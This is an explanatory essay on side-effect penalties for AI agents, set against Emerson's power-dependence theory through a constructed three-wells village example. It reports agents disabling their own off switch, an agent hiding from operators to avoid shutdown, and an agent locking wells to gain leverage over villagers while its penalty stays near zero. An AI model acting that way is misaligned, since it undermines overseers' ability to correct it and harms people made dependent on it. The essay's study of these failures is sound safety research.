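# Whether side-effect penalties on world states register the loss of human alternatives

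## What are side-effect penalties, and why do people's alternatives matter?

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings in ways its task did not require. AI safety researchers worked out the main versions between 2018 and 2022, mostly for simulated agents that learn by trial and error. They had the modest aim of preventing accidents such as a robot smashing furniture on its way to fetch a box. The formulas compare states of the world and have no separate term for what people could do without the agent. But people's alternatives to the agent depend on things in the world, so the penalty might rise when the agent destroys those things, even though nobody designed it for that.

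### Charging an agent for what it changes

Most of this work describes the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step the environment is in some state, a complete description of it at that moment as the agent's model records it. The agent takes an action, and the probabilities of each possible next state depend only on the present state and the action. "Markov" refers to this lack of dependence on earlier history. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy assigns an action to every state, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later reward counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps is worth about 0.35 now.

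An agent has no incentive to protect anything its reward function leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example, in which a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, since a detour takes time and sparing the vase earns no reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. Worse, an agent whose reward ignores most of its environment will accept a major disruption there for even a tiny gain on its task.

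*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward that a designer would ideally write into a task part and an environment part. The task part is fairly easy to specify, because the task is what the designer was thinking about. The environment part has to cover everything that ought to stay as it is. The paper connects this to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of working out what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

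Language-model agents have the same problem in office work. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, gave small open models a simulated calendar, mailbox and task list, with written instructions to ask before any irreversible action. On one test set, the base model, before any extra training, made 94 deletions and sends that the user had not confirmed. As a remedy, they label each tool as, for instance, read-only or destructive. This is sensible for 18 office tools but helps less where the agent acts on a world that nobody has labelled, which is the harder case that general penalties try to address.

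Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed that at every step the agent should receive

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the ordinary task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. In the second term, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline it is compared with, such as the starting state or the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing. Doing nothing is an action in the model, called the no-op, and is equivalent to switching the agent off for one step. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states, and β sets how heavily that distance weighs against the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues' deviation measure, relative reachability, is the average, over all states, of how much less able the agent is to reach each state than it would be from the baseline.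 Other authors define these components differently, but Lindner and colleagues found that this form covers most proposals in the literature.

The formula should deter avoidable side effects but allow those a task requires. Suppose an agent must get from A to B quickly and a vase stands on the shortest route. In a second case, the agent must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but only the first is avoidable. For illustration, let each breakage produce a one-off deviation of 0.1 and let β be 50, so the penalty for each is 5. Walking round the vase reduces the reward by only 1 because of the lost time, so the agent walks round it. The reward for the omelette is 20, so the agent breaks the eggs. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a flat rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, however high the reward for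 it.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty. An agent may therefore do something terrible even when the penalty rises by the right amount. If the designer raises β to prevent this, the agent also starts to give up useful behaviour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measures this trade-off in language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. An explicit penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the agents who had asked for help succeeded less often by the same margin. This penalty was easier to design than a general one because someone had already worked out which favours did damage, so it could target the harm directly.

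Amodei and colleagues argue for penalizing change, even though many changes are harmless, because the existing state of things may already reflect human preferences, so a disruption is more likely to be bad than good. They acknowledge that this penalty is a stand-in for one on harm to the interests of others, which is what people want to avoid. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to prevent it. Lindner and colleagues similarly describe a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to the part of the reward that concerns the environment.

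A side-effect penalty that stands in for harm can penalize changes that hurt nobody, which is the usual complaint. It can also penalize too lightly a change that looks minor in a description of the world but badly damages somebody's position. Losing a fallback is a likely example, since the person may not have been using it. Explaining why the loss would still matter requires an account of what a fallback does for the person who has it.

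### Dependence and the power it gives

The standard account of power comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that power belongs to a relation between two parties. He objected to ranking people by how much power they have, as though power were a trait like height, because the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. On this view, calling someone powerful is meaningless unless we specify over whom.

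Emerson built the theory on dependence. Party A depends on party B when A has goals that B can help or hinder. Two things fix how much:

- A's dependence rises with A's "motivational investment" in those goals, that is, with how much A wants what B controls.
- It falls with the availability of those goals outside the relation with B.

Emerson's theory specifies only the direction in which each variable affects dependence. Although Emerson used the words "directly proportional" and "inversely proportional", he did not intend a computable formula, and he left the question of how the two variables combine to experiment. Availability includes how easy an alternative is to take up. An employee with other job offers depends less on the present employer if one of those jobs would be easy to take, but a job at the far end of the country is a poor alternative.

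Emerson defined the power of B over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could potentially overcome, and set it equal to A's dependence on B (P_BA = D_AB). For example, a loan agency's power over a home builder who needs capital grows with the builder's desire for the house and shrinks as more agencies become willing to lend. If the other agencies close, the first one gains power over the builder without doing anything.

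The word "potentially" means that B has power before making any demand, though the power shows only when a demand meets resistance. The power is also not limited to one subject. In Emerson's example, one person depends on another for love and respect, and the other draws them into crime. On this account, somebody who controls a necessity can ask for things that have nothing to do with it.

Two parties usually depend on each other, and their relation is unbalanced when one depends more. Emerson listed four changes that would restore balance. The weaker party can want the goods less or develop other sources of them. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker, or it can lose its own alternatives, as employers do when workers organise. Destroying the weaker party's alternatives makes the relation less balanced and removes one of these ways to restore balance.

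Emerson wrote about persons and groups, and an AI agent is neither, but this matters little when the question is how much people depend on the agent. A village's dependence on a supplier comes from what the villagers want and where else they can get it, whatever the supplier's nature or motives.

Sociologists have tested in the laboratory whether people get worse terms when they lose alternatives, and Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016) review the results in *Social Exchange Networks*. The usual design goes back to an experiment that Karen Cook, Emerson and two colleagues published in 1983, which used a network of five positions. The experimenter randomly assigns each participant a position to keep throughout. Connected participants then bargain over how to divide a fixed amount, making offers and counter-offers until they agree or time runs out. A pair that fails to agree gets nothing. In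 most of these studies, a participant can close a deal with only one partner per round. The 1983 experimenters also withheld information about the network to limit the influence of participants' ideas about fair shares.

An earlier experiment by Cook and Emerson, from 1978, bears most directly on alternatives. It compared two kinds of exchange network. Within each network, everyone had the same number of partners. In the balanced networks every exchange was worth the same, while in the unbalanced ones exchanges with the central person were worth more than exchanges among the others. The earnings gap between the central person and the rest shrank to a very low level in the balanced networks but persisted in the unbalanced ones. People at the edge of the unbalanced networks had as many alternatives as the central person but earned less because their alternatives were worth less, so counting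 alternatives would not have revealed their disadvantage.

Cook and Toshio Yamagishi later turned the idea into a prediction about prices, which they called equi-dependence theory. The most that one party can take is limited by the other's best alternative, and the predicted deal is the one at which the two are equally dependent. Suppose a supplier and a customer have 10 points to divide, the customer could get 4 elsewhere, and the supplier has no other customer. If the supplier holds out for more than 6, the customer leaves. The predicted split is 7 for the customer and 3 for the supplier, because each would then lose 3 points by walking away. If the customer no longer has the outside offer, the most the supplier can take rises from 6 to 10 and the predicted split becomes 5 each, so the customer gets 2 points less even though nothing else about the trade has changed.

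The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson tested ten theories of exchange against one another in 2008, and equi-dependence theory came ninth, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. But the leading rival tradition also explains weakness by a person's position in the network, particularly the risk of being excluded from a deal. Neuhofer and colleagues report that a later study from that tradition found that power differences shrink as a network gains connections. In a recent overview of exchange and power, Hasenour and Harrell still trace power to one party's reliance on another and to access to alternative partners.

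A more serious reservation is that the participants were bargaining over laboratory earnings. Experimenters also set the alternatives in advance, and no participant could destroy someone else's. If Emerson is right about motivational investment, losing an alternative should matter more when people cannot give up the good, but these experiments do not show how much more.

### Three wells and an AI agent

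In a constructed example, a village has three wells, any one of which can meet its needs. An AI agent also supplies water from its own source. Each well either works or does not, so there are eight possible combinations. In seven of them, at least one well works, so the villagers can refuse the agent's water.

Suppose the agent destroys all three wells. The villagers want water as much as before, but now they can get it only through the agent. In Emerson's terms, they have become much more dependent on the agent, which gives it much more power over them. This is true even if the agent never makes a demand, and even if it destroyed the wells only because they were in the way of a pipe.

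The agent's abilities have not grown. It pumps the same water from the same source, and it could always have shut the tap. But doing so would now be a disaster for the village instead of the nuisance it used to be.

That makes the example awkward for a well-known way of measuring power in AI systems. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It takes many possible reward functions, calculates how well the agent could do on each from a given state, and averages the results, adjusting for the reward the agent gets just for starting there. If the rewards of different states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end scores 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move elsewhere and settle there scores 2/3, because the better of two random draws is higher on average than a single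 draw. One of the paper's illustrations, "money is power", fits this definition because money widens what its owner can do. But a monopoly over a village's water is power in Emerson's sense, which comes from the villagers' lack of alternatives.

If we count only what the agent can do by its own acts, a penalty on growth in its options would stay at zero when the wells are lost, because the loss gives the agent no new options. A penalty on lost world states might rise, because an agent that cannot rebuild the wells can no longer bring about any state with a working well. With a model detailed enough to predict what thirsty villagers would concede, the first penalty might rise too, because their concessions might count as new options for the agent.

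## Whose options does relative reachability count?

Relative reachability counts the options of the acting agent. The formula averages over every state the world could be in, but it treats a state as reachable only if the agent could bring it about or wait for it to happen. It has no term for whether other people could bring that state about. Neither do two related measures, attainable utility preservation and the future task reward. Alexander Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, has argued that this matters less than one might fear, because an agent that does not gain power will mostly leave people's prospects intact.

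### The formula, symbol by symbol

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y if it follows the policy π. Chance can make N vary between attempts, so E averages over the possible outcomes. The reachability discount factor γᵣ is above 0 and at most 1, and if it is below 1, raising it to the power N makes distant states count for less. If γᵣ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The agent's current state has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has a reachability of 0.

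The maximum over π is the best result the agent could get if it dropped everything else and tried to reach y, so the formula measures the agent's ability. It does not search over anyone else's choices.

When γᵣ equals 1, reachability is undiscounted and equals the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y. If the agent's best attempt at mending a pump works half the time, and a failed attempt ruins the pump for good, the mended state has a reachability of 0.5. The undiscounted version penalizes only changes that the agent cannot undo, while the discounted version also penalizes changes it can undo, because undoing them takes time.

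Relative reachability then compares the current state sₜ with the baseline s′ₜ:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. For each state s, the formula calculates how much less able the agent is to reach s from its current state than from the baseline. If the agent is equally or more able to reach s, the loss is zero. The formula then averages these losses over all |S| states.

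Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two vases, which has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. When both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both intact or the state with only the second broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. With discounting, the loss of the state with only the second vase broken counts as γᵣ instead of 1, because that state was one step away to begin with. The penalty is then (1 + γᵣ)/4, or 0.475 if γᵣ is 0.9.

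Breaking the first vase also brings the agent a step closer to the state with both broken. The "max(…, 0)" in the formula sets this gain to zero, which Krakovna and colleagues call truncation. They also consider an absolute version, which counts gains and losses alike. In the two-vase case, this raises the discounted penalty only slightly, from 0.475 to about 0.52.

The choice had a larger effect in an environment where the agent could disable its own off switch. An agent that has been switched off can do nothing, so disabling the switch preserves its options, which counts as a gain over a baseline of doing nothing throughout. Agents with the truncated penalty disabled the switch, while those with the absolute penalty left it alone. However, the absolute penalty also discourages the agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

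Other people affect these numbers only through the transition probabilities, the chances that one state follows another. This is easier to see if we write reachability one step at a time. For any x other than y,

R(x; y) = γᵣ · max over a of Σ_z p(z | x, a) · R(z; y)

The agent chooses the action a, and p(z | x, a) is the probability that the next state is z. That probability has to account for everything else that might happen, including what people do. Suppose the agent breaks a village pump and its model predicts that a mechanic will mend it within a week. The agent can reach the mended state by waiting, so the breakage adds no penalty if reachability is not discounted. If the model predicts that nobody will mend the pump, and the agent cannot mend it either, the penalty rises.

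In both cases the formula uses only a prediction of what the mechanic will do, not what she could do if she wanted to. If a villager is able to dig a new well but the model predicts that they won't, that ability adds nothing to the reachability of states with a new well, whereas the agent's own ability to dig one adds a great deal, even if the agent never digs.

Krakovna described the method the same way on the AI safety podcast AXRP, saying that relative reachability "basically compares what kind of options the agent has" after acting and the options it would have had after doing nothing.

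### What the Box experiment showed

An older measure, plain unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. Its formula is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). Any irreversible act therefore receives the maximum penalty of 1. Breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this weakness in a small grid called Box, where a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Neither route allows a full return to the start, because even after pushing the box back from the right, the agent is on the wrong side of it. Plain unreachability is therefore 1 on both routes and gives the agent no reason to take the longer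 one. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner route, because every state in which the box is somewhere else becomes unreachable.

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which builds a table, by trial and error, of the long-run reward to expect from each action in each state. They earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every move. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. On their scale, 1 stands for the safe route and 0 for the corner. The agents with no penalty and with the unreachability penalty scored 0, while those with relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1. These results held for every baseline the researchers tried.

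Poor tuning does not explain why unreachability failed. For every penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β, the weight on the penalty, and kept the one that did best on a hidden score that included safety. But this procedure makes the successful penalties look better than they would in practice, because a designer outside the laboratory would not have that score.

The experiment has a more basic limit. Only the agent acts in the Box world, so the experiment could not have revealed a gap between the agent's options and other people's. The result is still good evidence that relative reachability responds to the size of a loss.

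### Swapping one option for another

A simpler approach might be to count the agent's options and penalize any fall in the total. Empowerment, an existing measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, is close to such a count. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about the resulting state. When outcomes are deterministic, empowerment depends only on how many different states the agent can produce, so two possible states give one bit and four give two.

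Empowerment can stay the same while the set of reachable states changes. In the two-vase example, this happens if only the first vase is broken now but only the second would be broken in the baseline. Either way, the agent can reach two states, by leaving things as they are or by breaking the remaining vase. Empowerment is one bit in both cases, so there is no decrease to penalize. Relative reachability compares states individually, so it gives a penalty of 1/4 for losing access to the state in which only the second vase is broken. The agent has gained access to the state in which only the first is broken, but truncation stops that gain from cancelling the loss.

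This is an advantage when people's alternatives are at stake, because an agent cannot make up for closing a well by opening an unrelated possibility. But relative reachability still counts only the agent's loss of access to states with a working well.

### Attainable utility and future tasks

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. As Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define it, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside the real task, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

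Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The symbol ∅ stands for the no-op, in which the agent does nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect under the i-th auxiliary function if it took action a now and then did its best on that function alone. The penalty adds up the differences between Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, ∅) across the auxiliary functions. The vertical bars make each difference absolute, so gains count as well as losses. The designer then divides the total by a scaling term, such as the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and multiplies by a weight λ.

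Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing. An action that changes them to 8 and 7 has a raw penalty of 2 + 1 = 3. Dividing this by 10 + 6 = 16 gives about 0.19, and with the paper's default λ of 0.67, the agent loses about 0.13 of reward.

The auxiliary functions need not describe anything that people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough for good behaviour in their gridworlds, which suggests that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Relative reachability is close to a special case of this measure, with one reward function for each state that gives a reward of 1 for reaching it. Both measure the agent's own abilities, since each Q-value assumes that the agent itself acts optimally.

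The choice to penalize absolute differences, gains as well as losses, was made with people in mind. The agent has to remain able to do the right thing, but its designers also have to remain able to correct it. An agent that hides from its operators to avoid being switched off may well have gained options by doing so, and a penalty on losses alone would not count those gains. Of these definitions, this one comes closest to protecting something that people can do, and it does so by limiting what the agent gains.

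The future task reward starts from the other end. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, ask why side effects matter at all, and answer that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. A broken vase matters because somebody may later ask the agent to put flowers in it. They therefore pay the agent for staying ready:

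future task reward(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one particular state, and F(i) is the task's probability, which the paper makes equal for all states. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to that state, so it measures the state's reachability. The factor D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, as if the next task had a 1 − γ chance of beginning at each step.

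The full version of the method adds an imaginary second copy of the agent, which starts the future task from the baseline state. The reward for a task arrives only once both copies have completed it. In a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain outcome, the reward therefore depends only on how long the slower copy takes. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a goal is two steps from the baseline but five steps from the agent's current state. The reward for that goal is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the relative reachability penalty is 0.9² − 0.9⁵, or about 0.22. The two always add up to the baseline's value, here 0.81, which doesn't depend on what the agent does. Anything that raises the reward therefore lowers the penalty by the same amount, so the two measures produce the same incentives.

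The 2020 experiments repeated the Box test. An agent with no extra reward caused 1 side effect per episode. An exact version of the future task reward eliminated the side effect, and a small neural network that approximated it reduced the average to 0.22. In a harder puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the approximation averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 without the extra reward. So the approach was hard to scale up at the time, even as a measure of the agent's own options.

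Both justifications assume that people get what they want through the agent. Turner and colleagues imagine designers who notice a mistake, correct the reward function and need the agent to still be capable of the right behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues imagine someone giving the agent its next job. Protecting the agent's abilities makes sense if people will meet their needs this way. But on this view, a village with three working wells is hardly better off than a village whose agent could reopen the wells on request. In Emerson's terms the difference is large, because villagers who have to ask depend on whoever they ask.

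### The objection that only the agent's abilities count

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) make this complaint about all three methods, noting that each measures only how the agent's actions affect the agent's own future abilities. They specify that relative reachability refers to reachability by the acting agent. In their view, an agent acts safely only if it takes account of the wellbeing and agency of others, since what helps one party may hurt another.

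The gap matters most when the agent and the people around it have different abilities. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, shows this in a simulated kitchen where one agent cooks and another later cooks its own meal. One version of the first agent is based on the future task reward. That version values the next cook's task, but judges how easy the task will be as if it would be doing the cooking itself.

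This is good enough when the two cooks are alike. The first agent closes the fridge to keep the ingredients fresh, because it would need them too. But the next cook may be allergic to peanuts the agent has been cooking with. Wiping the kitchen down takes one step and disinfecting it takes two. The agent has no allergy and sees no benefit in disinfecting, so it only wipes, and the next cook cannot make a meal at all. In a milder case, a tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf, and a shorter cook needs an extra step to get it.

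These cases were built to illustrate a principle. The researchers told the first agent exactly what the next cook would want, and they left out the comparison with a baseline that the full future task method uses, so the results do not show how often such failures would occur. But the reasoning does not depend on the kitchen setting. If an agent can easily do something that people cannot, a measure of the agent's abilities will understate what people have lost. The problem should also get worse as agents improve, because an agent that can repair more is penalized for fewer losses. The researchers propose including other agents' expected returns in the reward.

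Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP (2021), put a similar point to Turner. Filan said a broken vase seems bad because he can no longer put it on the table, rather than because of what the robot might have done with it. Turner replied that convenience was a big reason for measuring the robot's abilities. A designer knows which actions the robot can take, but the actions available to a human are hard to list.

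Turner's more substantial defence was that if people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how far their prospects can fall, because they can always have the agent do what they want. This assumes that the agent's success is a fair measure of the person's, which Turner conceded "isn't always true". For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person can.

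Dependence threatens the other condition, that people can still correct the agent. Villagers with a working well can switch off a misbehaving agent and draw their own water. If the agent is their only source of water, switching it off means going thirsty, so they have a strong reason not to do it even if they still can.

### Turner's reply: impact and the pursuit of power

Turner answers the objection in full in a series of essays under the name TurnTrout, and begins by agreeing that people are what matter. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, TurnTrout (2019) argues that an event has a large impact on someone if it greatly changes how well they can get what they want. Physical change is a poor guide to this. Rearranging stars that nobody will ever reach would change the state of the world enormously, yet it would matter to no one. Losing your keys or being locked in a room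 can matter a great deal to you, even though the world hardly changes.

This describes the villagers' loss better than relative reachability does, since it concerns what they can attain. Turner still does not propose that an agent's penalty measure changes in what people can attain, because the agent would first have to identify people in its model of the world and work out what they want and can do. A measure based on people's own estimates would also be open to abuse. In a comment on the essay, TurnTrout gives the example of a person about to drive off a cliff. An AI could keep that person's estimate of their prospects high by distracting them from the cliff.

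Turner therefore looks for an indirect route and finds it in the catastrophic convergence conjecture. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) proposes that the best policy for an unaligned goal tends to be catastrophic because the agent has an incentive to seek power. A goal is unaligned, roughly, if the best way to pursue it is not what people want. A catastrophe is an event that destroys somebody's ability to get what they want, and an objective catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, does this to many agents with many different goals.

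The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that people's long-term prospects remain reasonably good as long as they keep control of the future, because with time and resources they can build something better. The second is that agents, unless they value harm for its own sake, have reason to take that control away only to gain power for their own goals. Two agents that both want power will compete even if neither bears the other ill will, because both need the same resources. In Turner's example, Ogre and Giant cannot both be king.

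If both claims are true, a designer can protect people without describing them by penalizing the agent for gaining power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The agent will then have no reason to seize what people need. TurnTrout adds that such an agent would not make a special effort to empower anyone, but it would not obstruct them either.

Turner also saw that an agent able to help people won't necessarily do so. He imagines someone who takes over another person's settlement and fortifies it. The new owner can do anything with the land, including giving it back, while the previous owner can do very little with it. The new owner's ability to return the land doesn't help the previous owner unless the new owner chooses to use it. Turner hopes that a penalty on gaining power would prevent the takeover.

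There are reasons to doubt the second claim. Part of its support comes from mathematical results about which policies are best for many different goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to theorems of this kind, including a theorem by Turner and colleagues. Turner has also since rejected the essay's assumption that a reward function specifies what a trained system will pursue. On his later view, reward shapes a system during training, but the finished system may not aim at reward at all. That would weaken every penalty in this section, since they all work by changing the reward.

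Even if the conjecture is true, it may not support a penalty on power, as Joe Collman argued in a comment on the essay. He gave the analogy that people teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but it does not follow that they would live if they had oxygen. Similarly, catastrophes might tend to come from the pursuit of power, but an agent that had stopped pursuing it might still cause one. Turner allows for exceptions, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war.

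### Leverage without new abilities

To test the reply on the well example, suppose that the agent padlocks the three wells instead of destroying them, and keeps the only key. The villagers lose all three of their alternatives, but the agent can open the wells whenever it likes, so it can still reach every state it could reach before. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is therefore zero. Discounting adds a small penalty for the time it would take to undo the locks.

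Turner could answer that leverage is worth having only for what it brings. If thirsty villagers would trade land for water, locking the wells should improve the agent's prospects on any goal that needs land, and attainable utility preservation penalizes improvements. But the penalty is tiny, because each Q-value is calculated on the assumption that the agent will act optimally from then on. Before it locked the wells, the agent could already have locked them and demanded the land, so its Q-values for those goals already reflected its ability to get the land.

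Suppose one auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 when the agent gets the land. Getting the land takes ten steps if the wells are already locked and eleven if the agent still has to lock them. With a discount factor of 0.996, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the two values are about 0.961 and 0.957. Locking the wells takes away the village's entire independent water supply but changes this attainable utility by about 0.004.

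Turner and colleagues found the same weakness in their off-switch test. The agent had two steps to disable the switch. Disabling it at the first step had a penalty of only 1, because an agent that did nothing could still disable it at the second. Measured against an agent that had actually been shut down, the penalty would have been 250 at the same discount factor. They solved this by comparing what the agent could do after several further steps of inaction, by which time the chance to disable the switch would have passed. This does not help the villagers, because the agent can still lock the wells however long it waits, so its unused ability to lock them still counts as power it already has.

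The agent could always have locked the wells, so it was already powerful by Turner's definition, but the villagers could refuse its terms until it locked the wells. A penalty on gains in Turner's kind of power can therefore stay close to zero while the agent's power in Emerson's sense grows from almost nothing to control over the village's water.

This does not refute the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which concerns catastrophes and the reasons agents have for causing them. The loss of one village's water supply is small on that scale, and an agent with no use for the villagers' land has no motive to extort it. But the agent might still lock the wells, perhaps because they lower the pressure at its own pump. Side-effect penalties were meant for accidents of this kind, to which an argument about the pursuit of power hardly applies.

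## When does the penalty register a lost alternative, and how strongly?

Destroying somebody's alternative raises the relative reachability penalty if four conditions hold:

1. The agent's model records the alternative, so that a state with it differs from a state without it.
2. From the baseline, the agent could have reached states that contain the alternative.
3. The agent can no longer reach those states. (With discounting, it is enough that reaching them takes longer.)
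4. The alternative would not have disappeared anyway in the course of events that the baseline describes.

All four follow from the difference R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), which the formula computes for each state s. If the model has no feature for wells, no state in the sum contains one. If the agent could not have reached a state from the baseline, R(s′ₜ; s) is 0 and there is no reachability to lose. If the agent can reach the state as easily as before, the difference is 0. Without discounting, padlocking the wells therefore incurred no penalty, because the agent kept the key. If a landslide would have buried a well by now, a baseline that follows events without the agent has no well either, so the agent incurs no penalty for having filled it in.

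The penalty counts only alternatives the agent could have reached, so it leaves out any that only people could create. If the agent cannot dig and its model predicts that the villagers won't, ruining the site of a possible fourth well adds no penalty for the lost option, even though it was one of Emerson's ways for the villagers to restore balance.

### Why a replacement does not cancel the loss

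The best argument that the penalty protects alternatives comes from truncation, the rule that sets gains to zero. Suppose the agent fills in a well and connects every house to its own supply. Each household may now have more water than before. The agent is still penalized, because it can no longer reach the states in which the well works, and it gets no credit for new states that the pipes make possible.

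In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent replaces the sushi on a restaurant's conveyor belt with a vase, and gaining the vase does not make up for losing the sushi.

This matters because an agent can make people dependent while improving the service they get. A penalty that measured only whether the villagers had water would not register their dependence. An attainable utility penalty whose only auxiliary goal was to keep them supplied would not register it either, since the agent could pursue that goal through its pipes.

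Relative reachability also ignores how often people use something. A well that nobody has used for twenty years counts as much as one used every day. This is an advantage for fallbacks, which people may leave unused for years and then need badly.

### Three losses, each cheaper than the one before

The size of the penalty is less encouraging. Suppose the model of the constructed village records each of the three wells as working or broken. Nobody can restore a broken well, but the agent can reverse everything else. The other features then drop out of the calculation, because the agent can reach all their values both before and after it breaks a well, leaving only the eight combinations of working and broken wells. When all three wells work, the agent can reach every combination by breaking the necessary wells.

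| Well the agent breaks | Combinations in reach before | Combinations in reach after | Undiscounted penalty | What the villagers have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 1/2 | Two wells, either of which is enough |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 1/4 | One well, which is enough |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 1/8 | Only the agent's supply |

These figures compare the situation just before each loss with the one just after it. They assume the agent is penalized only once for each loss, and whether it is depends on the baseline.

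Losing the first well makes the villagers less secure, and losing the second leaves them without a spare, but they can still refuse the agent's water. Losing the third makes them dependent on the agent, yet it adds the least to the penalty. This is because the penalty measures how many combinations the agent has ruled out, and each loss halves the number that remain, so each loss rules out fewer than the one before.

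The calculation does not depend on the wells supplying water. If the model also includes an ornamental vase, there are sixteen combinations. Breaking the vase first adds a penalty of 1/2, the same as the agent received for the first well. Losing the three wells then adds 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The nth irreversible loss of this yes-or-no kind adds 1/2ⁿ, whatever is lost. After ten such losses, the eleventh adds 1/2,048, even if it is the village's last well. The agent would gain nothing by breaking vases to reduce later penalties, because each broken vase still increases its total penalty. But once an agent has caused many such losses, further losses can add little to that total.

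The agent need not have caused the earlier losses. Suppose a drought dried up two wells before the agent arrived. If the model still includes states in which those wells work, the penalty for breaking the last one is 1/8. If the designer left the dry wells out of the model, the penalty is 1/2, even though the villagers' position is the same in both cases.

### When only the agent can rebuild

Suppose the agent can rebuild any well in ten steps, but the villagers cannot rebuild one. Without discounting, the penalty for breaking a well is zero, because the agent can still reach every state. With a discount factor γᵣ of 0.99, the value Krakovna and colleagues used in their discounted experiments, putting a state ten steps further away reduces its reachability by at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. Only half of the states have that well working, so the penalty is at most about 0.048, compared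 with 1/2 for a well that nobody can rebuild. The total penalty for breaking all three wells is at most about 0.14, compared with 7/8 if nobody can rebuild them.

An agent that could rebuild a well in a single step would receive a penalty of at most 0.005. The designer could make the delay count for more by choosing a lower discount factor. At 0.9, the maximum penalty for one well rises to about 0.33. But a lower discount factor would also increase the penalty for ordinary reversible actions. In their tests of attainable utility preservation, Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors produced a substantial penalty just for moving around.

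An alternative that only the agent can restore is hardly an alternative in Emerson's sense, since these villagers can get a well only through the agent. They can ask for a well instead of water, but the agent can refuse either request or attach conditions to it. The requests differ mainly in that a rebuilt well would free the villagers from having to ask again. If the agent, or whoever controls it, profits from their dependence, the agent has a reason to refuse to rebuild the well.

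Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the discounted measure, which accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for any reward the agent would have to give up on the way. The measure therefore counts a destroyed well as nearly intact if the agent could rebuild it quickly, even if rebuilding it meant giving up a great deal of reward.

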